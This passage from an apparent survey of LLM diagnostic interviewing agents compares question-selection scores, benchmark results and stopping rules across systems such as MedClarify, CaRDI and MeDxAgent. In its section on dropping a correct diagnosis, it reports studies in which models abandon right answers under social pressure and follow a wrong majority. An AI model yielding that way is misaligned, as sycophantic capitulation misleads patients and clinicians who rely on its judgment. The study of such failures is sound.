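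In the chest-pain example, Question 1 would score 0.30, meaning it is expected to remove 30% of the current uncertainty, and Question 2 would score 0.23.

To check the score, the researchers took 200 points in these games and, for each one, paired two questions that different models had written from the same history. A graduate-level annotator saw the history and the candidate pool, and chose the question they thought would narrow the pool more. The annotator didn't know the hidden target, the scores, or which model had written which question. They chose the higher-scoring question in 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise.

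This is decent evidence that the score measures something people recognise as narrowing the possibilities. But there was only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, and 76.5% might be close to the best possible or well short of it. The researchers also left out pairs with almost identical scores, which probably made agreement a little easier.

Models that asked higher-scoring questions generally identified the target more often, but models with similar scores still differed substantially in final accuracy. When the researchers gave several models the same completed questions and answers, stronger models named the target more reliably, so part of the difference came from how well models used the answers. Entropy fell quickly at first and then often levelled off, because the models were better at ruling out most candidates than at telling the last few similar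 ones apart. Questions also drew more "pass" answers as games went on, but several strong models still did well.

All of these results come from a game rather than from patients. The candidates were equally likely at the start, and the answers were almost always right. When two other models agreed on a definite yes or no, the answering model matched them 99.9% of the time. In medicine, common diseases are far more likely than rare ones, and patients forget, misunderstand and leave things out. I expect redundant questions to have little value in medicine too, but the 76.5% figure may not carry over.

 

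### Measures that need no probabilities

Evaluators can avoid the question of whose belief to use by counting things instead. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, count facts. They used GPT-5-mini to split 1,000 cases into small, self-contained facts, some held by a simulated patient and the rest by a gatekeeper. Their information coverage rate is the share of these facts that the agent brings out:

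coverage = relevant facts collected ÷ all relevant facts in the case

Coverage is easy to compute because every reply from the patient or the gatekeeper draws on identifiable facts, and it doesn't require estimating how likely any disease is. Across the ten models that Long and colleagues tested, those with higher coverage generally made more correct diagnoses. The GPT-5 models were a clear exception, with relatively high success despite low coverage, as were the Qwen2.5 models, which had high coverage but lower success. Larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed better than smaller ones while collecting only slightly more facts. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-pro covered more of the essential topics than GPT-5.4 but diagnosed far fewer cases correctly.

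Coverage seems more useful for comparing procedures with the same model. Making the model write out its reasoning before each action raised both coverage and success for GPT-5-mini and the largest Qwen2.5 model, and lowered both for a much smaller one. The procedure may also have improved the model's reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the extra facts caused the extra successes.

The main weakness of coverage is that it counts every fact equally. A decisive symptom and a minor detail of the patient's history each add one to the total, even if the detail is equally common in all the diseases being considered and so provides zero bits of information. An agent that asks three well-chosen questions and stops will score lower than one that works through a long checklist. Coverage can also miss the value of a negative answer. A no to Question 2 lowers the probability of acute coronary syndrome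 from 0.20 to 0.05, but it earns credit only if the case file records that the pain doesn't spread. Otherwise the simulated patient expresses uncertainty.

The turn limit can also restrict coverage. Each reply from the patient contains at most two facts and the interview lasts at most 16 turns, so questions to the patient can reveal at most 32 facts. Cases from one of the five sources, a collection of real hospital records, contain about 43 facts on average, roughly half of them examination findings. Full coverage of these cases depends on how many results the gatekeeper returns at once.

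*A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) describes Q4Dx, which reports the mean number of questions an agent needs to reach the correct diagnosis. Its synthetic cases come in versions that reveal 100%, 80% or 50% of the symptoms at the start. Q4Dx also scores the accuracy of the agent's first hypothesis and how efficiently its sequence of questions converges on the right disease. The accuracy of the first hypothesis resembles an opening-complaint score, except that half of a symptom list can be much more informative than a patient's first sentence.

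The mean number of questions is easy to understand and relates directly to the patient's time. But evaluators must decide how to count cases that the agent never solves. If the mean covers only solved cases, an agent that solves 40 of 100 cases after an average of three questions looks more efficient than one that solves 80 after an average of five. A lucky guess also gets full credit. An agent may also name the right disease after its second question and abandon it after the fourth, and only the evaluator, who has the answer, can tell that it should have stopped after the second.

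*Asking the Right Questions*, an earlier account of Q4Dx, describes the goal as reaching an accurate diagnosis with as few and as short questions as possible. Counting questions ignores their length, so an agent could improve its score by combining four questions into one. A sick person may be less willing than a simulated patient to answer such a question.

Where a medical guideline sets out a fixed path to a decision, evaluators can check whether a model obtains the findings needed to reach that decision, which is a stricter test than coverage. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* applies this test to 59 diagnostic algorithms, mostly from a clinical textbook. The researchers hid the last one to four findings on a path and recorded whether the model obtained the ones it needed. Irrelevant facts do not count. The test works only when the guideline leads from a given set of findings to a single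 recommendation, which leaves out the many patients whose findings fit several diseases.

*The Dialogue That Heals* gives separate scores for success at the task, skill in questioning, efficiency, conversation and the patient's experience. Readers can therefore see whether an agent is efficient because it asks good questions or only because it asks few.

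## Choosing the next question

An agent can also use the scores in the previous section to choose what to ask. It writes several candidate questions, estimates how useful each would be, and asks the best one, whereas a language model without a score asks whatever question seems appropriate.

### One agent, step by step

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built an agent that goes through four steps in every round.

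In the first step, the model lists five specific diseases and gives each a confidence score between 0.1 and 1. The scores must rank the diseases sensibly but don't have to be accurate probabilities.

In the second step, it writes five candidate questions. Four are each meant to refute the leading disease and support one of the other four on the list. The fifth is meant to find diseases that aren't on the list. This is a reasonable defence against premature closure.

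In the third step, the model imagines a yes and a no to each question, and writes a new list of diseases with new confidence scores for each of the two answers. The agent then scores the question:

score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × difference between the two lists + 0.15 × spread of confidence

The difference term relies on the International Classification of Diseases, which sorts diseases into chapters such as digestive disease or pregnancy. It is high when yes and no answers point to diseases in unrelated chapters, so a question that separates a stomach problem from a heart problem scores higher on this term than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia. A language model rated how closely each pair of chapters is related. The last term favours questions that leave confidence spread over several diseases. This conflicts with the first term, but Wong and colleagues included it so that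 the agent would keep considering rare conditions.

Their information gain also differs from the standard formula because it gives yes and no equal weight, however likely each answer is. In the chest-pain example from the previous section, Question 1 (does the pain burn after meals?) gave 0.452 bits and Question 2 (does it spread to the arm or jaw?) gave 0.348. With equal weights, both give 0.43 bits, because a yes to Question 2 counts as much as a no even though only one patient in five says yes. The agent may therefore overrate questions whose informative answer is rare.

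In the fourth step, the agent asks the patient the chosen question and updates its probabilities with Bayes' theorem. A disease newly added to the list starts with the average probability of those already on it. The agent also flattens the probabilities slightly after each update, so that the most probable disease doesn't approach certainty too soon. It can ask up to ten questions.

In one published case, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain for an hour, caused by acute pancreatitis. An agent without the selection step used most of its ten questions to ask about the heart, lungs and large blood vessels, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain went through to his back, then about nausea and vomiting, then about alcohol, and diagnosed pancreatitis.

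### What the 27-point gain consists of

Wong and colleagues tested the agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, on 469 cases from three collections. These were 170 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, 129 from MEDIQ, and 170 from MedQA, a set of exam questions. They hid everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. The figures below are top-1 accuracy in percent, and the last column is the unweighted average of the three collections.

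| Condition | Image Challenge | MEDIQ | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, masked case | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary follow-up questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 37.8 |
| MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Single answer, complete case | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 45.7 |

MedClarify's headline gain is 26.9 points over a single answer from the masked case. The single-answer model never received any further information, so this comparison shows that questions help but is weak evidence about how to choose them. Ordinary follow-up questions gained 21.2 points, which leaves only 5.7 points as evidence about question selection. MedClarify also needed slightly fewer questions per case, 8.96 against 9.81.

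Even the 5.7 points can't be attributed to question selection alone. Wong and colleagues write that the systems differed only in how they chose questions, but MedClarify also used the Bayesian update, which they elsewhere say explains part of its faster fall in entropy. They report that a version using plain information gain did worse than one using the full score. The plain version also lacked the Bayesian update, so the comparison can't show how much the adjustment for related diseases contributed.

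The gain also varied with the model. On the MEDIQ cases, selection raised DeepSeek-R1 from 33.3% to 41.1%, but GPT-5.1 only from 48.1% to 50.4%, or three patients out of 129. A stronger model may already write good questions without selection, though a three-patient difference could be chance.

A more serious problem is that the agent could get test results by asking the simulated patient, which held the complete case and would report scan results as readily as symptoms. When Wong and colleagues hid one category of findings at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging and only 7.2 without symptoms. In one dialogue, about a man with leukaemia and a painful rash, MedClarify asked whether anyone had tested him for cold agglutinins (antibodies that make red blood cells clump in the cold) and then asked for the result, which few patients could give.

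Question selection helped most when the hidden information was a test result. On the Image Challenge cases with imaging hidden, MedClarify scored 23.7 points higher than a single answer and 22.8 points higher than ordinary questions, so ordinary questions had gained less than one point. With laboratory results hidden, MedClarify's leads were 11.5 and 9.8 points. MedClarify beat ordinary questioning in every category, but much of its measured skill was in getting test reports from a simulated patient, and someone typing at home usually has no such reports to give. Access to these reports also helps explain why the recovered share was about 73% for ordinary questions and 93% for MedClarify, compared with about 36% for GPT-4 in the tests by Johri and colleagues.

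### Estimating the gain with a language model

MedClarify scores a question by having a language model estimate how likely each diagnosis would be after each possible answer. ACTMED, the system of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses a similar method to choose laboratory tests. For each available test, a language model generates ten plausible results and estimates the probability of disease after each one. ACTMED then picks the test whose results would change that probability most on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

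The paper's example shows how choosing the test that leaves the lowest entropy can favour a worthless one. The model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of disease, and a good test would raise this to 60%. Entropy would then rise from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, whereas a worthless test would leave both the estimate and the entropy unchanged. Divergence would be 1.08 bits for the good test's result and zero for the worthless one's.

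Averaging over all the possible results removes this problem if the probabilities are consistent. Suppose that the good test's other result would lower the chance of disease to 2%. To be consistent with the starting figure of 10%, the alarming result must occur about 14% of the time, and the test then scores 0.21 bits by both methods. But ACTMED instructs the model to vary the results it generates and to allow for both sick and healthy patients, so it may generate alarming results too often. If half the generated results were alarming, the test would score −0.09 bits by entropy, below the worthless test, and 0.58 bits by divergence. Divergence would exaggerate the benefit but still rank the good test first, which seems to be the best argument for ACTMED's use of divergence.

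Choosing tests by divergence rather than entropy had a clear advantage for hepatitis C and a small one for diabetes and kidney disease. Each patient received three tests, and the model then judged whether the disease was present. With GPT-4o, accuracy on hepatitis C was 83.9% with divergence and 77.0% with entropy. On diabetes it was 68.2% and 67.3%, and on kidney disease 99.9% and 99.4%. The hepatitis C dataset, where the gain was largest, had only 112 people. ACTMED also chose laboratory tests for one suspected disease at a time, so these results are only indirect evidence about choosing questions for a patient who might have any of several diseases.

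ACTMED did show one benefit of calculating the value of each test. When GPT-4o and its smaller version named the most useful test directly, they relied heavily on the tests they rated best for the disease in general. For diabetes, they chose these tests almost exclusively, regardless of the patient. ACTMED varied its choices more and was more accurate.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that the result depends on which probability the agent requests from the model. The agent can ask what the model would believe if the patient said yes, as MedClarify and ACTMED do. Or it can ask how likely a yes would be from a patient with reflux, from one with muscle strain, and so on, and calculate the rest itself. The two methods should agree by Bayes' theorem, but with language models they generally don't. Choudhury and colleagues prefer the second method when the possible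 answers are simple, because a model can assign probabilities more sensibly to "yes" and "no" than to every disease it knows.

They tested this in games of twenty questions with 100 hidden targets in each category. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
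| Picked the best of several candidates by its own judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Calculated the gain from imagined beliefs | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Calculated the gain from the likelihood of each answer | 93 | 86 | 64 |

For "things", choosing questions by calculating the gain from imagined beliefs worked worse than choosing them without a formula. That is some reason to think MedClarify could choose better questions, although these games involved no patients and the answers were mostly clear. Keeping an accurate record of earlier answers mattered even more. BED-LLM discards any candidate that conflicts with earlier answers, and without this check GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

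The formula must also account for questions whose answers are unpredictable whatever the truth is. Half of all patients might say yes to "Do you feel tired?", but if that proportion is the same for every disease, the answer doesn't help identify which one a patient has. A score based only on how uncertain the answer is would still rate the question highly. When Choudhury and colleagues used such a score, GPT-4o's result on celebrities fell from 86% to 64%.

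Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, avoid the issue by assuming that every disease gives a definite yes or no to each question. In their experiments they also treat all the diseases as equally likely. The best question is then the one that splits the remaining diseases most evenly. Their system also simulates several further rounds and adds the gains from likely follow-ups to a question's score. It raised the success rate by an average of 38.1% over direct prompting, across the game Twenty Questions, troubleshooting and a simplified diagnosis task. But the two assumptions leave out a lot of medical knowledge. Under them, Questions 1 and 2 in the chest-pain example would tie, because each separates one disease from two others.

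A system can also do well for reasons other than how it chooses questions. *Ask Patients with Patience* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent had the highest diagnostic scores of the systems compared, on 100 simulated patients built from real consultations. The agent is supposed to pick the question that leaves the least entropy, but the published formula sums over the possible answers before calculating entropy. If the imagined answers cover everything the patient might say, this sum just gives back the probabilities the agent started with, so every question gets the same score. The agent also used a medical manual and phrased its questions in everyday language, and either could have produced the improvement.

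### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

Suppose the agent in the chest-pain example has to decide whether to refer the patient to hospital. A missed case of acute coronary syndrome counts as 10 units of harm and a needless referral as 1. Referral then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of acute coronary syndrome is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. That probability starts at 20%, so without asking any questions the agent refers everyone, with an expected harm of 0.80 units per patient.

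After Question 1, the agent refers only the patients who say no, since burning after meals points to reflux. After Question 2, it refers only those who say yes. Out of 100 such patients, the results would be:

| | Referred | Coronary cases missed | Needless referrals | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Question 1 | 47 | 2 | 29 | 0.49 |
| Question 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |

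Question 2 provides less information than Question 1, but it is the better question here because it leads to decisions with a lower total loss. Per hundred patients, it misses two more coronary cases but avoids 25 needless referrals. Question 1 would be better if a missed case counted as more than 12.5 times as bad as a needless referral. Choosing this way therefore requires someone to decide how bad each error is, and a fairly small change in those values can reverse the choice.

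CaRDI, the system of Zhou and colleagues, chooses questions by expected clinical loss. This loss gives equal weight to whether the leading diagnosis is wrong and to the share of the correct differential diagnosis missing from the agent's list, with severe diseases counting double. If the correct differential gave reflux a weight of 0.5, muscle strain 0.3 and acute coronary syndrome 0.2, doubling the weight of acute coronary syndrome would raise the share lost by omitting it from a fifth to a third (0.4 of 1.2).

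A question can therefore lower the loss by keeping a dangerous disease in the differential, even if the leading diagnosis stays the same. CaRDI maintains separate probabilities for how likely each disease is and whether it belongs in the differential. The agent considers up to eight questions at a time and looks two questions ahead. It adds a penalty of 0.02 for each question and chooses the one with the lowest expected total of loss and penalties.

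### How far the CaRDI results carry over

Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 patients from DDXPlus. The agent began with the patient's age, sex and one positive finding, and most methods could ask up to ten questions. The researchers adapted the rival methods to the same task. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the results were:

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Questions asked | Errors when the true disease was severe |
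|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 33.1% | 0 | 67.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 64.7% | 5.4 | 30.4% |
| ACTMED | 84.9% | 6.2 | 20.9% |
| BED-LLM | 87.3% | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| CaRDI | 96.4% | 3.6 | 3.3% |

Going from 33% to 96% in under four questions is a large improvement, but choosing by clinical loss doesn't explain CaRDI's nine-point lead over BED-LLM. When Zhou and colleagues made CaRDI choose by entropy and kept the rest of the system, accuracy was essentially the same, at 96.6%. Clinical loss had given a three-point gain in accuracy after a single question, but this had apparently disappeared by the end of a full interview. Clinical loss did improve the list of alternatives. The share of cases in which the agent left out at least one severe disease from the correct differential fell from 39% to 30%, and the average loss fell from 0.075 to 0.059.

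CaRDI's lead most likely comes from its probabilities, which are based on 100,000 DDXPlus training records. The language model's output had a weight of only 0.02 even at the start, so accuracy was almost the same with three different language models, between 96.1% and 96.7%.

*DDXPlus* (2022), which introduced the dataset of the same name, describes about 1.3 million synthetic patients generated from a proprietary medical knowledge base and a commercial diagnosis system. The dataset covers 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history. Kesmen and colleagues explain that the diagnosis system follows rules and that the diseases all involve cough, sore throat or difficulty breathing. The training and test patients come from the same generator. Before each interview, CaRDI therefore had good estimates of how that generator's patients would answer, and the true disease was always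 one of the 49.

No clinic has a table of probabilities this well matched to its patients, and real patients' answers don't come straight from a record as they did in DDXPlus. CaRDI also multiplies the probabilities of separate answers as if they were independent, which may be less of a problem with generated patients than with real ones.

One of the paper's examples raises a similar doubt. A patient with viral pharyngitis, a throat infection, first reports a cough. When the agent chooses its next question by entropy, it asks about pain, is told yes, and wrongly favours a general upper respiratory infection. When it chooses by clinical loss, it asks about increased sweating, is told no, and gets the diagnosis right, although entropy rises slightly. Sweating is an odd thing to ask about here, and the question may work mainly because of how the generator assigns symptoms.

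The improvement in the differential also depends partly on its length. On average, CaRDI listed 15.2 of the 49 diseases and ACTMED listed 3.8, and a longer list leaves out fewer dangerous conditions. But a list of 15 diseases would not help a patient much. When Zhou and colleagues cut both lists to three diseases, CaRDI's loss was still about 13% lower than ACTMED's, because its leading diagnosis was right more often.

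A second test used four-option exam questions from MEDIQ, where CaRDI had no such table of disease probabilities. CaRDI scored 66.9% and Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 63.5%, with about six questions each. This 3.4-point gain is probably a better guide to other settings than the nine points on DDXPlus, though it comes from one small language model and a comparison with a different method. It isn't evidence for weighing severe diseases more heavily, because this test counted all wrong answers equally. The agent also picked its questions from a prepared bank, where each question led to a fact in the case. In one example, it asked what further imaging information was available and received a CT report, much as MedClarify did with its simulated patients.

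### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask good questions, so that it doesn't have to calculate the value of several candidate questions at every turn. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards the model for successful interviews, and the model gradually comes to favour the questions that led to them. It is hard to tell which question earned the reward, because one answer may be useful only in combination with another. ProMed, a 2026 method that Zhou and colleagues cite, addresses this with Shapley values, which credit each piece of information with what it adds on average across all the orders in which the pieces could arrive.

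Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues note that learned policies usually need a lot of task-specific training, which can limit how well they work elsewhere. CaRDI shows how large the advantage of training on matching data can be, since it reached about 96% accuracy with learned probabilities whether it chose questions by entropy or by clinical loss. A questioning policy trained on DDXPlus would have the same advantage with other DDXPlus patients, so researchers would need to test it on patients from another source before concluding that it chooses questions well.

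## Using the answers and deciding when to stop

A good question doesn't help if the agent uses the answer poorly. The agent may ignore the answer, stay with an early guess despite it, stop before asking the question that would have settled the matter, or reach the right diagnosis and then drop it. Some of the models that Johri and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested lost accuracy by using answers poorly, and did better when given their own interviews rewritten as paragraphs.

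Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar loss outside medicine. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as programming and school arithmetic, into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Averaged over 15 models and six tasks, scores were 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Scores fell by only about 5% when the models received all the pieces at once, so the splitting itself lost little information. Each model attempted each task ten times. When the pieces came over several turns, a model's best attempts were only 16% worse on average, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to offer a full solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely on that solution even after more pieces arrived.

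Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models still have the problem. Their training method brought small models to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn scores, so training can prevent much of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a breakdown in the interaction between user and model, not a lack of ability. If they are right, the loss may be smaller in medical interviews, because a diagnostic agent is normally told that it is conducting an interview, whereas Laban and Hayashi never told their models that more information was coming.

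### The MeDxAgent experiments

Sanghvi and colleagues tested many ways of handling the answers in a medical interview. Their benchmark, MeDxBench, has 4,421 written cases from five public collections and covers 20 specialties. The basic agent has two parts, both prompts to the same language model. One writes the next question, and the other reads the conversation and lists the candidate diagnoses. The researchers improved this agent in three stages:

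- **Prompts.** The agent asks for age and sex first, and the question writer knows how many turns remain.
- **Separating questions.** From turn 10, the question writer also sees the three leading diagnoses and asks questions that should distinguish between them.
- **Helpers.** A summarizer rewrites the conversation as a clinical summary. Ten simulated physicians, nine of them specialists, each propose three diagnoses. A database linking symptoms to diseases supplies more candidates. A fourth helper lists the evidence that is still missing.

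The results with GPT-4o were:

| Version | Accuracy | Turns per case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 47.1% | 16.3 |
| With the new prompts | 51.7% | 16.2 |
| With separating questions from turn 10 | 52.8% | 16.0 |
| With the summarizer only | 54.9% | 19.2 |
| With all four helpers (MeDxAgent) | 57.4% | 19.2 |
| Full information | 66.8% | – |

MeDxAgent closed 52.3% of the gap between the basic agent and full information. This figure differs from the recovered share used earlier because the basic agent already interviews the patient. It is based on averages that give each collection equal weight, so the 200 CRAFT-MD cases count as much as the 1,489 from MedQA. If every case counts equally, the basic agent scores 46.2%, MeDxAgent 56.0% and full information 67.7%, and MeDxAgent closes about 45% of the gap.

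Three of the four helpers lowered accuracy by one or two points when added alone, yet removing any of them from the full system also lowered it. Sanghvi and colleagues explain that when several simulated physicians named the same disease, this inflated the agent's confidence and ended interviews too soon. Those interviews were indeed shorter, averaging 15.3 turns compared with 16.0 without the simulated physicians. The researchers give the same explanation for the symptom database, but interviews that used it were slightly longer, at 16.5 turns. The helper that listed missing evidence obtained more informative answers but tended to steer the questions towards confirming the leading diagnosis. When that diagnosis was wrong, the agent kept gathering detail about the wrong disease.

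### When to start narrowing down

Accuracy depended on when the agent started asking questions to separate its leading diagnoses. It was 34.7% when the agent started at turn 2, 50.4% at turn 5 and 52.8% at turn 10. Without any such questions it was 51.7%, so the best timing gained about one percentage point and the worst lost 17. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that asking these questions early does harm than that asking them late helps.

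Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring, giving too much weight to a first impression. At turn 2 the agent knows little more than the complaint and the patient's age and sex. In the first chest-pain example, it might use its questions to tell a heart attack from reflux and never ask about the sore throat that pointed to pericarditis.

The simulated patient probably increased the harm. It replied "I don't know" in 68.7% of turns when narrowing began at turn 2, compared with 60.0% when it began at turn 10. A real patient could often answer no to a question about the wrong disease, which would help rule that disease out. Sanghvi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between accuracy and the share of "I don't know" replies across their 15 versions of the agent, but it weakens to about −0.25 without the turn-2 version.

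*CLIMB* reports signs of anchoring in ordinary interviews too. In simulated patients with several conditions, the researchers compared the condition behind the opening complaint with another that was equally severe. A separate model call estimated the probability of each from the transcript alone, without the agent's hypotheses. The condition behind the complaint was rated more probable by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 when the agent stopped, typically after 12 of its 20 questions. The growing gap must therefore reflect which questions the agent chose to ask. In 46% of consultations, the other condition never emerged from the transcript before the agent stopped, compared with 31% for the condition behind the complaint. The size of the final gap is uncertain, with a range of 2 to 29 points.

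### Summarizing before diagnosing

The summarizer was the only helper that improved accuracy when added on its own, by 2.1 points when it wrote a paragraph and 1.8 when it filled in a structured form. Removing it from the full system lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, more than removing any other helper did. The summarizer also made interviews about three turns longer, but the extra questions don't seem to explain the gain, because accuracy stayed at 52.8% when the researchers forced every interview to 20 turns without a summarizer. The more likely reason is that language models were trained on far more written case descriptions than transcripts, so they use the same facts better in that form.

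Laban and Hayashi saw a similar benefit from repetition. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when the information arrived in pieces. Restating all the pieces at the end raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half the loss. The recovery may have been incomplete because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation. Restating at the end is also impractical when nobody knows which turn will be the last, and restating everything at every turn raised the score to only 65.3.

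### Whether the design carries over to other models

Sanghvi and colleagues also ran the system on Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 without changing the prompts or the confidence threshold. Their results only partly support their claim that each stage consistently improved on the basic agent and that the full system remained the strongest version. The averages below come from their accuracy figures for the five collections.

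| Model | Basic agent, average | Separating questions, average | Full system, average | Basic agent, PubMed | Full system, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| Grok-4.1 | 51.5% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.6% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 65.8% | 60.5% |

On the 988 PubMed case reports, the full system lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for Grok-4.1 and 5.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. With so many cases, these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the drop came when the four helpers were added. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the helpers gave no average gain over separating questions, and the new prompts alone gave none over the basic agent.

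The average gains of about 2.5 and 3 points also come largely from CRAFT-MD, where the two models gained 8.5 and 9.0 points on only 200 cases. The average rises for all three models, so the design does carry over in a weak sense. But using it on a new model without testing it could easily make diagnoses worse for some kinds of case.

### Answering too early

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure broadly, as giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask, abstain, refuse or refer the patient. They removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, and five frontier models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced this but did not eliminate it. Exam questions normally include a right answer among the options, so the test may exaggerate how readily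 the models would commit to an answer in a consultation.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tested the timing of answers directly with a benchmark named MINT. They split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed 11 models one piece per turn. The models asked no questions. In one condition, the models saw the diagnostic question and its answer options at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information before answering. In the other, they saw the question only with the last piece. The table gives accuracy on the MedQA cases for four of the models.

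| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, almost always answered before it had seen any of the case. GPT-5-mini lost 19 points by answering early but recovered nearly all of them by revising its answer as it saw more of the case. An interviewing agent that ends the consultation with its first diagnosis could not recover this way.

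Stronger models mostly changed their answers for the better. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of the MedQA cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-2-7B made more right MedQA answers wrong than they corrected, although the researchers describe improvement as a pattern across all models. Waiting can also leave cases unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered in 21.7% of the MedQA cases when it saw the question first, so its 93.2% covers only the rest.

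Laboratory results often triggered an early answer. In cases with ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer right after the laboratory results 75.0% of the time when they came at turn 2, but only 13.9% of the time when they came at turn 5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 36 cases, but the difference is large enough to be convincing. An agent that obtains a test result early may therefore need a rule that makes it continue taking the patient's history.

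### Dropping a correct diagnosis

Patients often mention what a relative, another doctor or a website has suggested. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the evidence in the MINT cases and asked them for a diagnosis without providing answer options. They then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours, with no new findings, and asked the models to reconsider. Depending on the model, final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower with the clinicians' opinion than with the neighbours'.

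When given the clinicians' opinion, GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases and withdrew it without giving another in 4.2%. When it switched to a wrong diagnosis, it chose the one the clinicians suggested 87.9% of the time. MedGemma-27B, another medical model, went from right to wrong in 30.9% of cases. The source of the advice itself mattered, because in otherwise identical conversations GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% when the advice came from clinicians and 71.8% when it came from neighbours.

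It can be reasonable for a model that is often wrong to give weight to experienced clinicians, and a test containing only bad advice will make any deference look harmful. The researchers therefore also told the models about panels of five clinicians who disagreed. All seven models became more accurate as more of the panel supported the correct diagnosis. In a version that kept the earlier conversation fixed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 62.4% with one supporter and 90.0% with four. It scored 82.9% when the prompt named both diagnoses without a vote count, so its accuracy was about 20 points lower when four of the five clinicians favoured the wrong diagnosis. The models seem to follow the majority whether it is right or wrong, so the vote helps only when the majority is right.

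Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found that models give up a justified "none of the above" more readily than a correct answer. They offered wrong alternatives one at a time and counted a case as failed once the model switched. On clinical challenge cases from *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than when it saw all the options together. When no option was correct, the share of cases in which it kept "none of the above" fell by 29.5 points. A test that measures only how often a model gives the correct diagnosis would miss most of this weakness.

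### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as ten questions for every patient. This is predictable, but it wastes questions on easy cases and may end hard ones too early. A confidence threshold adapts the number of questions to the case, provided that the system's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *MoBayes* combines a budget with a threshold. The system asks a minimum number of questions, then stops as soon as one disease's probability passes the threshold. If none has passed it when the budget runs out, the system gives no diagnosis. A higher threshold makes its diagnoses more reliable but leaves more patients without one.

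Sanghvi and colleagues' MeDxAgent can stop an interview early once its confidence reaches 95%, and must give its best guess at turn 20. When they removed the threshold and ran every interview to the end, accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 51.7% with early stopping. They conclude that the confidence rule is well calibrated, but the comparison shows only that nearly four extra turns per case brought no net gain. To establish calibration, they would need to show that diagnoses given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. The extra turns raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the PubMed reports but lowered it by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CRAFT-MD and the exam questions. The threshold also matters little in the full system, where 88.9% of cases ran to all 20 turns. Most of MeDxAgent's interviews therefore have a fixed length, whereas many consultations in *MedRoundsQA* ended before the limit.

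A third option is to weigh the benefit of another question against its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this formula:

net value of a question = expected value of the best decision after the answer − value of the best decision now − cost of asking

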